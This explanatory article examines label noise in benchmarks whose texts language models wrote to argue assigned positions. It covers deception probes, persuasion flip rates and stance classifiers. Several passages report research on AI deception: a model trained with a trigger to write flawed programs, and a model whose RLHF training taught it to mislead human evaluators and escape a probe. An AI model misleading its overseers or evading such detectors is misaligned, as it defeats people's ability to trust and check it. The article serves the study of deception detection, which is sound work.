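# Label noise in benchmarks built by prompting language models to argue assigned positions

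## How these benchmarks are built and where their labels come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each item has a label, the answer that counts as right in scoring. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) defines label noise as errors in the available labels. Most large datasets contain some label noise because annotators lack information, make mistakes or disagree about subjective cases.

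To study how models handle persuasion, deception or disagreement, researchers need many texts that argue for a known side. They tell a language model which side to argue and record that side as the label before anyone reads the text. This adds label noise because the model sometimes refuses, hedges or argues for the opposite side, and the mislabeled text stays in the benchmark unless a later check removes it.

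### The construction, step by step

The builder starts with a question that has a known answer or with a debatable claim. Many questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Next the builder picks the assigned position, which is the answer or side that the text should defend. This is usually a wrong option for an exam question and "for" or "against" for a claim. The builder then writes a prompt that instructs a language model to write a short argument for that position, and adds the resulting text to the dataset with its intended label, the one that follows from the instruction. Finally, other models, or the same model in a fresh session, read the text, and the builder scores their answers.

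In *The Power of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data for Stance Detection*, Wagner, Ziegele and colleagues (2024) labelled generated comments by the position the model was told to take. They wanted German comments on Swiss political questions, so they prompted Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write as a forum user who "is in favor" of the topic or who "is not in favor". They gave the first half of the comments on each question the label 1 and the rest the label 0, regardless of what the comments said. The label 0 means "against", but someone who is not in favour of a proposal may simply be undecided. The comments were also machine-translated from English into German, which could have changed or obscured their stance. Wagner and colleagues used the comments to train a classifier, so wrong labels would weaken the classifier rather than distort the score, as they would in a test set.

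Builders choose this method mainly because it takes less effort than collecting arguments written by people. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) uses model-written arguments in its persuasion benchmark because human-written counter-arguments are hard to collect at scale. Prompting also lets builders have the same model defend every wrong option of a question, in one sentence or in ten, and produce exactly equal numbers of texts for the two sides of a debate.

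Several kinds of test use this method. Research on deception detection needs both honest and dishonest texts, which Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) obtained in *Caught in the Act* by having models argue for right and wrong answers to MMLU questions. Tests of resistance to persuasion show a model an argument for a wrong option and measure the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons. Knowledge-conflict tests give a model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training and check which of the two its answer follows. In stance classification, a model reads an argument and identifies which side of a claim the argument supports. Tests of safety under pressure give a model arguments for doing something it ought to decline and record whether it still declines.

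### One question taken through the pipeline

In an invented example, the question is "Which planet has the shortest day?" and the options are Earth, Jupiter, Mars and Saturn. The right answer is Jupiter. The builder assigns Saturn and asks a model to write two sentences arguing for it. The first three rows below show texts the model might return. In the fourth row, the source dataset marks a wrong answer as correct, so the builder mistakes Jupiter for a wrong option and assigns it instead of Saturn.

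| Text | Answer on file | Assigned position | Actual stance | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saturn is the most flattened of all the planets. Spin is what flattens a planet, so Saturn must turn the fastest." | Jupiter | Saturn | Saturn | Valid argument for a wrong option |
| "Saturn turns once in about ten and a half hours, which is astonishing for its size. Only Jupiter, at just under ten, is quicker." | Jupiter | Saturn | Jupiter | Opposite-side item |
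| "Gas planets have no solid surface, so astronomers measure their days in several ways. Each method has its strengths." | Jupiter | Saturn | Neither | Off-target item |
| "Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours. Saturn needs about half an hour more." | Saturn | Jupiter | Jupiter | Answer-key error |

The argument from flattening is the kind the builder wanted. It draws a false conclusion from a true premise (Saturn's low density also helps to flatten the planet), and it could persuade a reader who doesn't know the conclusion is false. Its actual stance, the side the text supports when read on its own, matches the assigned position.

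Opposite-side items are harder to spot than they look in a table. The text about Saturn's ten-and-a-half-hour day opens by praising the speed of Saturn, the assigned option, and names Jupiter as the answer only in the final sentence, so a search for the word "Saturn" would pass it. Off-target items are more varied and include outright refusals, balanced surveys of both sides, and texts about something else.

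The answer-key error comes instead from the source dataset. The writing model did as the prompt required, and any reader would agree that the text argues for Jupiter, but the key marks Saturn as correct, so a sound argument looks like an argument for a wrong option. Checking only the stance of the text will therefore never find the error. The error also reverses the scoring, because a model that first answers "Saturn" is marked correct, then loses a point when it reads the argument and correctly changes its answer to Jupiter. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object to single flip rates because they count corrections and capitulations alike. Their experiments use short scripted pushback rather than full arguments, but the objection applies equally to both.

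### Random noise and noise that follows the side

The noise rate of a benchmark is the share of items whose recorded label is wrong. It does not measure how the errors are distributed, which can matter as much as their number. Frénay and Kabán distinguish errors that occur completely at random, errors whose probability depends on the item's true class, and errors whose probability also depends on the item's features. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) represents noise that depends only on the true class as a table of probabilities, T<sub>ij</sub> = p(ỹ = j | y = i), the chance that an item of true class i has the recorded label j. Noise is asymmetric when items of a class are more likely to receive one particular wrong label than another.

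When arguments are written to order, the builder assigns the label before the model writes the text, which reverses the usual order. The builder can therefore directly measure the probability of each actual stance given the assigned position. For a debatable claim, these probabilities form a table with two rows for the assigned positions, "for" and "against", and three columns for the actual stances, since a text can also support neither.

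The effect of label errors depends on which assigned side they come from, as an invented example shows. A builder orders 1,000 arguments, 500 for a claim and 500 against it. The model argues the opposite side in 2% of the "for" assignments and 10% of the "against" assignments, which gives 10 + 50 = 60 wrong labels and a noise rate of 6%. But 540 of the texts actually argue for the claim, and 50 of them (9.3%) are labeled "against". Of the 460 texts that argue against it, only 10 (2.2%) are labeled "for". If the 60 errors had been split evenly between the two assignments, 6% of each group would be mislabeled and the groups would still be equal in size. Frénay and Kabán list distorted class frequencies as a standard consequence of label noise.

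When a language model writes the arguments, errors may be more common on one side of a question, because developers train models to avoid falsehood and harm, and one side often sounds more false or harmful than the other. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Yulia Kumar in which several commercial models generated examples of bullying and biased text. The models tended to avoid writing certain categories of harm, which skewed the data. This evidence applies only by analogy, because Kumar's categories were types of abuse and not sides of an argument.

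People also sometimes fail to write what they were assigned. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open the other. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a requested relation. For about 10% of the pairs, four other workers each chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes, including the writer's, became the final one. *OCNLI* (2020), which describes a Chinese counterpart, reports that SNLI's final label matched the writer's in 91.2% of these cases and differed in 6.8%, while 2.0% had no majority. Because the writer's label counted as one vote, a different label won only when at least three of the four other workers chose it. These percentages concern three relations between short sentences and should not be applied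 to two-sided arguments written by machines, but the procedure can be. It is close to a blind reader test, in which a reader who does not know the assigned position says which side the text supports.

### A stance benchmark with generated arguments on both sides

In *A Benchmark for Cross-Domain Argumentative Stance Classification on Social Media*, Yuan, Xi and Singh (2025) set out to build a large stance dataset without human annotation. The dataset has 4,498 claims and 30,961 arguments in 21 domains, and models classify each argument as favouring the claim, opposing it or doing neither. The arguments come from three sources, and where an argument originated determines its label.

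| Source | Claims | Arguments | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit | 1,873 | 6,407 | The poster's own text counts as "favor"; comments that the poster credited with changing their view count as "against" |
| Two debate websites | 982 | 14,696 | The side under which the site lists the argument |
| GPT-3 | 1,643 | 9,858 | The side that the prompt requested |

For the generated third of the collection, Yuan and colleagues took contentious topics from the web and had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, turn each into a claim, such as "Halloween costumes should be allowed in schools". They then prompted it once per claim for three supporting and three opposing arguments, with instructions to write in the first person, not to announce that it supported or opposed anything, and not to summarise its points at the start. These instructions make the texts more like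 real comments and remove phrases that a simple program could use to detect the stance. Six arguments for each of 1,643 claims give the 9,858 in the table, with 4,929 on each side. Yuan and colleagues do not say exactly how each argument got its label, but they checked whether the arguments came "in the correct order", which implies that the first three were labelled "favor" and the last three "against".

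The items labeled "none" are in addition to the 30,961, and no one read them to assign their label either. For each claim, the builders drew arguments at random from other claims and kept those with a similarity score between 0.3 and 0.5. A lower score would have made the mismatch too obvious, and a higher one risked including arguments that do imply a stance. Their example pairs a claim about cancelling student debt with an argument about the burden of moral education on schools.

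Yuan and colleagues searched the generated part for refusal phrases such as "as an AI, I cannot" and found none. Three raters then examined 200 randomly chosen arguments and judged whether the model had refused and whether the response followed the prompt, with three supporting and three opposing arguments in the right order. By majority vote, the raters found no refusals, and 99% of responses followed the prompt. The few exceptions had failed to use the first person, so the sample contained no argument on the wrong side.

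Finding no errors in a random sample of 200 is a good result, but it is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, or roughly 150 of the 9,858 arguments. The raters also knew which side each argument was supposed to take, because the question they were asked included the expected order. Confirming that a text fits a known assignment is easier than identifying its side without being told, and a lukewarm or two-sided argument is more likely to pass. Yuan and colleagues describe no blind reader test. On the other hand, T5, a mid-sized model that they trained on all three sources, scored 0.933 out of 1 on the held-out generated items (macro-F1, a measure that weighs the three labels equally). That score rules out widespread random errors in the labels, but not errors that follow a pattern in the text, since a classifier can learn those too.

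### What the model was told and what the text says

Suppose the dataset entry for the second planet text reads "Saturn". The entry correctly records what the model was told, whatever the model wrote, but it is wrong as a description of the text. A mismatch between the instruction and the text is therefore an error only when the label is meant to describe the text.

For stance classification and persuasion tests, the label has to describe the text, because the model under test never sees the instruction. Deception research is less clear-cut. Boxo and colleagues train probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal activity while it processes text. A researcher who wants a probe to recognise a model under orders to mislead could defend keeping an item that argues the opposite side from the one assigned, since the model was still given the order. The same item is mislabelled if the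 probe is supposed to recognise misleading arguments. Some instructions also leave little in the text to check. *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared assistants prompted to be truthful, to mislead subtly or to argue for an incorrect answer. A subtly misleading text may contain no false sentence and take no open side, so its label has to be based mostly on the instruction.

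Researchers disagree about whether text written to order is deceptive at all. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something, and they consider it unclear whether a model told to play a deceptive character is making such an attempt. Boxo and colleagues concede that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. Under the labelling guide in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), arguing for a position counts as deceptive only if it involves fabrication or deliberately misleading framing. In *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) asked models to justify wrong answers but told them the answers had already been proven correct. If a model believed this, it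 was misinformed, though its text still argues for the wrong answer.

Even if a dataset has no mislabelled texts, a probe's success on it may not show that the probe detects falsehood. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half were truthful, and half were written in the role of a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers kept a question only if a language model prompted to grade texts passed all three models' answers, and the first author then checked the answers by hand. The labels describe the texts well, but every false answer came from a prompt that set up a character and every true one from a plain assistant prompt, so a probe could predict the labels perfectly just by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed true and false answers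 under the same character prompt, many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to separate them.

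## How often and why generated arguments miss the assigned side

Yuan and colleagues found no argument on the wrong side in their sample of 200, but the claims being argued were matters of opinion. An exam question has a right answer, so a model assigned a different option must argue for something false. Boxo and colleagues graded arguments of this kind in their work on deception probes, and the small open models they used often failed to follow the prompt.

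### Grading arguments for right and wrong answers

Boxo and colleagues tested six models. Four came from Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 family and had 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The other two were DeepSeek versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained to reason at length before answering. The questions came from 16 MMLU subjects, including business ethics, jurisprudence, nutrition and marketing. The researchers reduced each question to one right and one wrong option, and removed unsuitable questions using a language model's scores for how much each question depended on factual recall and how easily a writer could persuade an expert of each option.

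Each question had two assignments, one for each option, with the same prompt template. The template instructed the model to write a short argument that would persuade an expert, without mentioning the other option, and allowed it to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy. An evaluator model then checked whether the text argued for the assigned option, whether it referred to any other option, and whether its language was persuasive and formal.

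With 400 samples per model, 66.5% of Qwen 1.5B's responses and 79.2% of Qwen 14B's counted as deceptive. These percentages presumably cover only arguments for wrong options, since a model that followed every instruction would score 50% on an even mix of right and wrong options. If so, about a third of the smaller model's attempts and a fifth of the larger model's failed. Sampling error is four or five percentage points either way, so the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. Larger models were also better at arguing for the assigned option and leaving out the other, but adherence dropped when the assigned option was false.

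The shortfall is not a noise rate, because several kinds of text can cause it.

| What the model returns when assigned a wrong option | Does it argue for that option? | Is the intended label right? |
|---|---|---|
| An argument for the right option | No | No |
| A refusal that takes no side | No | No |
| An argument full of caveats | Graders may disagree | Yes, if the text still favours the assigned option |
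| An argument that names the other option to rebut it | Yes, but it fails the checklist's second question | Yes |
| A valid argument that the grader misreads | Yes, but the grader records a failure | Yes |

Boxo and colleagues do not report how many failures were arguments for the right option, the only failures that count as opposite-side items. *Jagged Judges* (2026), which examines language models as graders, has separate rubrics for refusal (the model declined the task) and hedging (opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats). A text that hedges heavily can still support its assigned side.

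Graders also make errors. If a model followed every instruction, a grader that wrongly rejected one valid argument in five, and made no other mistake, would report 80%, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen 14B. The checklist's second question could also cause errors, because "yes" means that the argument refers to other options, which is a fault, while "true" in the matching field of the answer form means that it doesn't. An evaluator that enters "true" for "yes" records the opposite of what it found.

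It is also unclear which grader produced the two percentages. Besides using the checklist, Boxo and colleagues prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to label arguments as deceptive or non-deceptive, and the wording of the result fits these judges at least as well as it fits the checklist. The judges saw the question, the options and the argument but not the answer key, so they could label a persuasive falsehood non-deceptive. GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-4o mini by 10 to 20 points in most cases, so the choice of judge could matter as much as the choice between the two Qwen models.

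The percentages describe the models' raw output, which may differ from the data used to train the probes. Boxo and colleagues introduced the checklist as a filtering step, so their training data should contain fewer failures, but they do not report how many arguments the filter removed.

### Earlier observations from debate experiments

Researchers had already noticed this weakness in older models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to a question about a science-fiction story, while a judge who had not read the story chose between them. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the wrong answer was always the one earlier annotators had rated the best distractor. The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which rank players by whom they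 beat. Debaters earned higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill.

The pattern changed when a single model argued alone, in a set-up called consultancy. Generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the most persuasive one helped the models more when they were defending the incorrect answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers and so had more room to improve on the other side. Arguments generated for a benchmark resemble consultancy because nobody replies to them, but benchmark builders often keep the first text the model returns, which may be poor. When Khan and colleagues sampled 16 arguments for one debate turn, persuasiveness scores varied much more on the incorrect side than on the correct side.

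A weak argument for the assigned side still has the right label, but a concession is closer to label noise. In their appendices, Khan and colleagues report that debaters and consultants often conceded when assigned the incorrect answer, even when the prompt explicitly told them not to, and conceded much less often when assigned the correct one. The researchers call this a "self-defeating bias", and they also list accidental support for the opponent among the debaters' common faults. In consultancy, minor edits to the prompt sometimes caused concessions on a further 2–3% of all questions, which is an increase and not the overall rate.

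Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe arguments that change sides partway through. They trained LLaMA-2-7B to imitate answers and arguments from earlier debate research. The model then chose one of two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for it. When it chose wrongly, its argument was often inconsistent. In one example it had chosen answer B, and a human evaluator complained that the text explained in detail why A was correct before giving points in favour of B. In another, some of the evidence offered for B supported A.

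These examples come with no count of how often such cases occur, and nobody had assigned the model its answer. But they show how hard it can be to tell which side such a text actually takes. A reader who stops after the opening sentences would label the first example A, while one who gives most weight to the ending would label it B.

### Evidence from more recent work

Newer studies address related questions, often with stronger models. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o hold spoken conversations about feminism, lasting up to 12 minutes, in an experiment with 616 participants. The prompt told the model to maintain with some participants that feminism had not gone far enough, and with others that it had gone too far. A third group talked to the model when it had no assigned stance, and their opinions became more pro-feminist, which suggests that GPT-4o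 leans that way by default.

Both assigned stances moved opinions in the intended direction, but the pro-feminist one moved them further. GPT-4o also used different rhetorical techniques for the two stances, and Frantzi and colleagues suggest that its default leaning affects how effectively it argues each position. The experiment does not measure how often the model missed its side. Its instructions were to hold the stance only if tenable, and the participants may have been more open to one position. Since opinions moved towards "too far" when GPT-4o was assigned that stance, it was probably arguing the assigned side most of the time.

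*Stance Drift* (2026) tests how well nine models preserve the stance of debate speeches, using a five-step scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Larger models tended to do better. Seven of the nine preserved "agree strongly" best, six of them more than 85% of the time. Eight of the nine preserved at least one stance less than 30% of the time, and for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B one such stance was "disagree". These results are not an estimate of label noise, because a speech that moves from "disagree" to "disagree strongly" counts as a failure even though it stays on the same side, and because the task differs from writing an argument for an assigned position. They do suggest that size alone does not make a model equally reliable on every side of a claim.

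### Limited ability

The simplest explanation for opposite-side items is that small models follow instructions poorly. The best evidence comes from Boxo and colleagues, who found that the share of responses counted as deceptive rose with model size within one family. The inconsistent arguments in the study by Wen and colleagues also fit this explanation. LLaMA-2-7B had picked its own answer, so its shift from one answer to the other looks like incoherence rather than resistance to an instruction.

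Limited ability could also explain why adherence drops for false options. A model can usually argue for a true answer by repeating good reasons from its training data, but for a false one it has to invent reasons and keep them consistent. A weak model would fail more often on the false side even if it had no tendency to be honest. Khan and colleagues anecdotally report a similar problem with GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, where debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case.

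Lack of ability probably accounts for much of the failure in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it is a less convincing explanation for a strong one. Part of the improvement with size may come from the grader, because larger models write more clearly and their texts are easier to grade. Khan and colleagues also saw concessions in models that were among the most capable of their time, including Anthropic's Claude 2.1.

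### Training towards truthful answers

Khan and colleagues blame the concessions on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model by rewarding answers that people rate highly. People tend to prefer correct answers, so the model learns to give them, and this conflicts with an instruction to defend a wrong answer. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing models with and without RLHF. They also conjecture that "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions without the usual safety training, would make better debaters.

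The closest they came to a test was changing the prompt to give the incorrect debater tips on how to deceive, which also revealed that its answer was wrong. The debater would then admit to defending the incorrect answer. A lack of material cannot explain the difference, because the question and the available evidence were the same. Instead, the models were less likely to defend an answer once the prompt indicated that it was false. Boxo and colleagues' prompt contains a milder hint of this kind, because it permits the model to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy. It is unknown whether that phrase increased the number of failures.

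Other observations favour the simpler view that models concede when they run out of things to say. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate research because concessions are rare there, mainly, they think, because its stories are long enough for a debater to find quotations that make a good distractor look right. They consider MMLU less suitable because it can be very hard to argue persuasively for a wrong answer. On datasets like MMLU, the debater often conceded or acknowledged the subtle errors it had introduced to reach the assigned answer, and changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Many of the benchmarks discussed here take their questions from MMLU, so they may have the same problem.

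Wen and colleagues found that RLHF does not always have this effect. After they applied it to their LLaMA model, its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another, both based on models of human judgment. When the researchers instead rewarded only the choice of the correct answer, the explanations were generally unconvincing. The effect of RLHF therefore depends on what the training rewards. A model rewarded for convincing people can get better at defending a falsehood, and rewarding honesty may weaken that ability, though neither study isolates the effect of rewarding honesty.

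Truth cannot fully explain the weakness, because it also appears on questions without a correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect its title describes, and GPT-4o's performance on feminism is consistent with it. "Belief" may be too strong a word, because the models in the debate experiments chose which of two stances to defend and switched much more often when the prompt described a judge who held the opposite view. Builders of stance benchmarks can still expect weaker texts on whichever side a model would not have chosen.

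### Refusals and concessions

Refusal is the best-documented cause of off-target items, and its frequency depends heavily on the model. Nikeghbal and colleagues found refusal rates from 0.1% to 41.3% when they asked models to argue for wrong MMLU options. A refusal that includes reasons can become an opposite-side item, while a bare refusal supports no side. In the invented planet example, a model might reply that it cannot argue for Saturn because Jupiter turns faster, and a reader would read this as an argument for Jupiter. The studies described here do not count such cases separately, so any estimate of how many opposite-side items begin this way would be a guess.

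A concession does more damage when the rest of the text dwells on it. People who argue well often grant a point and then answer it, but a language model can grant the point without answering it. The model writes each word as a continuation of the text so far, so once the text has admitted that Jupiter is quicker, a discussion of Jupiter's speed is a natural way to go on. This explanation is also conjecture, though it fits the texts that Wen and colleagues describe.

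Khan and colleagues found that concessions became more frequent when a second model criticised a draft and the debater then revised it. When the assigned answer was incorrect, the criticism could be impossible to satisfy, such as a demand for evidence that the story did not contain. The researchers reduced the problem by repeating the assigned answer in the revision request, telling the debater not to concede, and letting it ignore criticism that would compromise its argument. They also told the critic to offer help that would keep the debater on its assigned side. In a separate comparison, Claude 2.1 conceded less when they inserted a message in which the model confirmed its assigned answer before it began to write.

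A simple reminder of the assigned position helped, which would be unlikely if the models had conceded only out of honesty. Some of them probably lost track of the assignment as the text grew longer. Builders who have a model write long arguments or revise its drafts therefore have reason to repeat the assigned position immediately before the model writes.

Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise an argument, and Khan and colleagues then used the earlier draft. A benchmark builder who did the same would keep the item and its label, and nothing in the finished text would show that the model had refused.

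### Negated claims

A model can argue the wrong side of a claim that contains "not", even when it would readily argue either side. Suppose a builder assigns the side "against" for the claim "Cities should not ban cars from their centres", so the text should support a ban. The model may respond to the words "against" and "ban cars" and write a fluent, confident argument against the ban instead. A filter that looks for refusals or hedging would not catch this error.

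Negated exam questions can also lead a model to argue against its assigned answer. When a question is "Which of these is not a mammal?", an argument for the option "dolphin" has to claim that dolphins are not mammals. A model that overlooks the "not" will explain why they are mammals. A grader can make the same mistake and either pass the faulty argument or reject a valid one.

For arguments generated to support an assigned position, it is conjecture that negation in the claim causes models to miss the assigned side. *Stance Drift* found that "disagree" was poorly preserved, which is compatible with this explanation, but a text can oppose a proposition without using a negated sentence. The study by Frantzi and colleagues includes a mild counterexample, in which GPT-4o was more persuasive for the negated position, that feminism had "not gone far enough", though such a familiar phrase is an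 easy case. A benchmark builder could test the explanation directly with little effort by writing each claim in a positive and a negated form, generating arguments for the same underlying position with both, and comparing how many support the wrong side.

### What a deception probe trained on these texts detects

In most items the instruction and the text agree, because a model told to defend a false option writes an argument for it. A deception probe that separates these items from honest ones could therefore be detecting either the instruction or the content of the text. It could also be detecting writing quality, since arguments for wrong answers tend to be weaker and contain more concessions.

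Boxo and colleagues trained probes, which were simple logistic regression classifiers, on each model's internal activity at the last position of the text. The probes performed at chance for Qwen 1.5B, reached about 80% accuracy for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, and exceeded 90% for the larger DeepSeek model. Because the honest and deceptive prompts shared a template, the probes could not succeed by recognising a telltale phrase alone, as probes could in von Klinski and colleagues' data. To detect the assignment, a probe would need some internal sign that the option named in the prompt differs from the answer the model represents as true.

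That sign is easiest to find if the instruction is still in the input when the researcher records the model's activity, because activity at the last position can depend on everything earlier in the input. Boxo and colleagues do not say whether they kept the instruction, which makes their result hard to interpret. If they removed it and gave the model only the finished argument, their probes were responding mainly to the text.

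Their accuracy figures do not settle the matter, as a short calculation shows. Let e be the share of wrong-option assignments for which the model argues for the right option instead. If right and wrong assignments are equally common and there are no other errors, a probe that judged the content of every text perfectly would disagree with the intended label on e/2 of all items, so its measured accuracy could not exceed 1 − e/2. In the worst case, where every failure was an opposite-side item and no filter removed any, e is 0.208 for Qwen 14B and 0.335 for Qwen 1.5B, which gives ceilings of 89.6% and about 83%, respectively.

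Accuracy on Qwen 14B is about 80%, below its ceiling, so the probe could be detecting the content, the assignment or a mixture. Only a score above the ceiling would be evidence that it detects the assignment. On Qwen 1.5B, wrong labels in the test data could lower a perfect content probe's accuracy by at most 17 points, which is far too little to explain accuracy at chance. Wrong labels in the training data may have weakened the probe further.

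Boxo and colleagues made two checks. In the first, they repeatedly removed the direction in the model's activity that best separated the two classes, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 to nearly 100 rounds, depending on the model. They interpret this as evidence of many directions related to deception, but cues from the prompt, content and style could also produce many directions. In the second check, they measured how strongly each word of an argument influenced the probe's classification. The model wrote those words to carry out the assignment, so their influence is consistent with either deception or these other cues.

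The text in the example for that second check may contain little deception. The question was what a strategic alliance is, and the model had to defend "Formal agreement to share knowledge". The correct option described an agreement between firms to exchange resources to make products or services. Many strategic alliances involve sharing knowledge, so a model could argue for the wrong option with almost no false sentences. A probe that flags such a text as deceptive may well be responding to the assignment.

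Opposite-side items can help show whether a probe detects the assignment or misleading content. A researcher could train a probe only on items where the assignment and the text agree, then run it on arguments for the right answer that a model wrote when assigned the wrong one. A probe that detects the assignment rather than misleading content would flag these texts. The researcher could also run the probe on the same arguments with and without the instruction. If accuracy drops sharply without the instruction, the probe depended on it. Benchmark builders who delete every item that fails the checklist lose the items needed for the first test.

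Results from Wen and colleagues give a reason to take the distinction seriously, because they indicate that a detector can succeed on deception researchers have induced and still fail on deception nobody asked for. The team started from a probing method that had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation, at identifying the flawed programs of a model deliberately trained to write them when it saw a certain trigger. They modified the method to improve it and applied it to their own model, which had learned to write misleadingly plausible programs as a side effect of ordinary RLHF. The modified method did little better than chance on that model.

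This result comes from computer programs and a different kind of probe, so it applies to arguments only by analogy. The RLHF model also may not have represented its programs as wrong, in which case its internal activity contained no deception for a probe to detect. Either way, a probe's success on arguments that a model was told to write is weak evidence that it will detect a model that misleads people without being told to.

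Intended labels are defensible for a probe that only needs to recognise an order to mislead, but such a probe has limited practical value because anyone who can read the prompt already knows the assignment. Most people want a deception probe to detect when a model is misleading someone. For that purpose, a model told to defend Saturn that argued for Jupiter has behaved honestly, and labelling its text "deceptive" trains the probe to raise false alarms. Researchers with this aim should record each text's actual stance alongside its assigned position, train only on texts where the two match, and keep the rest for testing.

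## How wrong labels change scores

Mislabelled texts can cause false positives when a probe is trained on them, and they distort scores when they are in the test set. The size of the distortion depends on the noise rate and on how models respond to the mislabelled texts, so scores on two benchmarks with the same noise rate can be off by very different amounts.

### Flip rates

In a persuasion test with noise rate e, a share 1 − e of the items are valid. Suppose for now that the rest are all opposite-side items, whose texts defend the answer the model has already given. If f is the flip rate on valid items and g is the flip rate on opposite-side items, the measured flip rate m is

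m = (1 − e)f + eg.

For example, if e is 10%, f is 40% and g is 2%, the valid items contribute 36 points and the opposite-side items 0.2, so the measured rate is 36.2%. The model looks 3.8 points more stable than it is. This shortfall equals e(f − g), so it is largest for the most persuadable models. With the same e and g, a true flip rate of 90% is measured as 81.2%, and a true rate of 10% as 9.2%.

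If e and g are known, the true rate is f = (m − eg)/(1 − e). People usually estimate the noise rate e by reading a sample of the items. The estimate has to describe the items the model actually faced, because builders drop refusals and questions the model initially answered wrongly, which may change the noise rate. Off-target items need a separate term in the formula because an irrelevant text may flip models at a different rate from an argument for the right answer.

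The value of g may not be close to zero, even though an argument for a model's own answer gives it no reason to change, because models also change their answers when nobody argues with them. Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation with the user's pushback deleted and asked for the answer again. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in this control condition.

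The sentence that introduces the argument can also cause flips. When Huang and Zhang added a single line in which the user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence but gave no argument, Haiku 4.5 changed its arithmetic answers 68 to 75 points more often than in the control. A model this sensitive to disagreement may abandon a correct answer when the prompt implies it is wrong, even if the text that follows defends that answer. In the extreme case, g equals f and wrong labels don't change the flip rate, but the test no longer measures how the model responds to arguments.

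A control condition makes the effect of noise easier to calculate. Let c be the rate at which a model changes its answer when it reads no argument. If opposite-side items also change its answer at rate c, then subtracting c from the measured rate leaves (1 − e)(f − c), which is the true effect of the arguments, f − c, reduced by a fraction equal to the noise rate, e.

### When each model reads its own arguments

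Some benchmark builders have each model write the arguments that it later reads. Some models follow the writing instruction better than others, so the noise rate, the share of arguments that support the wrong side, differs between models. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that an argument written against a model's answer never changes that answer if it actually supports it. Model A has a true flip rate of 40% and a noise rate of 5%, so its measured flip rate is 0.95 × 40% = 38%. Model B has a true flip rate of 45% and a noise rate of 20%, so its measured rate is 0.80 × 45% = 36%. Model B is easier to persuade but appears more stable, because a fifth of the arguments it wrote against its own answers actually support them. With model A's noise rate fixed at 5%, the ranking reverses once model B's passes 15.6%.

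Giving every model the same arguments removes most of this risk. With shared texts and a noise rate of 20%, the ranking of these two models would reverse only if model A's flip rate on opposite-side items were at least 20 percentage points higher than model B's. At a noise rate of 10%, the difference would have to be 45 points. Differences that large are possible because some models readily yield to a hint of disagreement, but they should be uncommon among models with similar flip rates on valid items.

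### Accuracy of detectors and stance classifiers

A detector that sorts texts into two classes, such as honest and deceptive, gets credit in two situations: when it is right and the label is right, and when it is wrong and the label is wrong too. If its true accuracy is a, and labels in both classes are wrong at the same rate e, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a = 95% and e = 10%, this gives 85.5% + 0.5% = 86%. The formula equals e + (1 − 2e)a, so noise of 10% shrinks the difference between any two detectors to 80% of its true size but keeps them in the same order. Researchers then need more test items to tell the detectors apart.

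The calculation assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a text's true class. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) notes that this assumption is common in the literature, but it is doubtful for texts that argue assigned positions. A text full of concessions is more likely to have the wrong label than a blunt one, and it is also harder to classify.

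A detector with a true accuracy of 95% can score anywhere from 85% to 95% on a benchmark with 10% of its labels wrong, depending on which texts it misclassifies. If all its mistakes are on mislabelled texts, it classifies every correctly labelled text and half of the mislabelled ones correctly. Its mistakes on the other half match the wrong labels and are counted as correct, so its measured accuracy is 95%. If all its mistakes are on correctly labelled texts, its measured accuracy is 85%.

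As with the deception probes, wrong labels lower a perfect detector's score, here to 90%. A detector that scores higher agrees with some of the wrong labels, perhaps because it learned the same pattern of errors from training data produced by the same generator.

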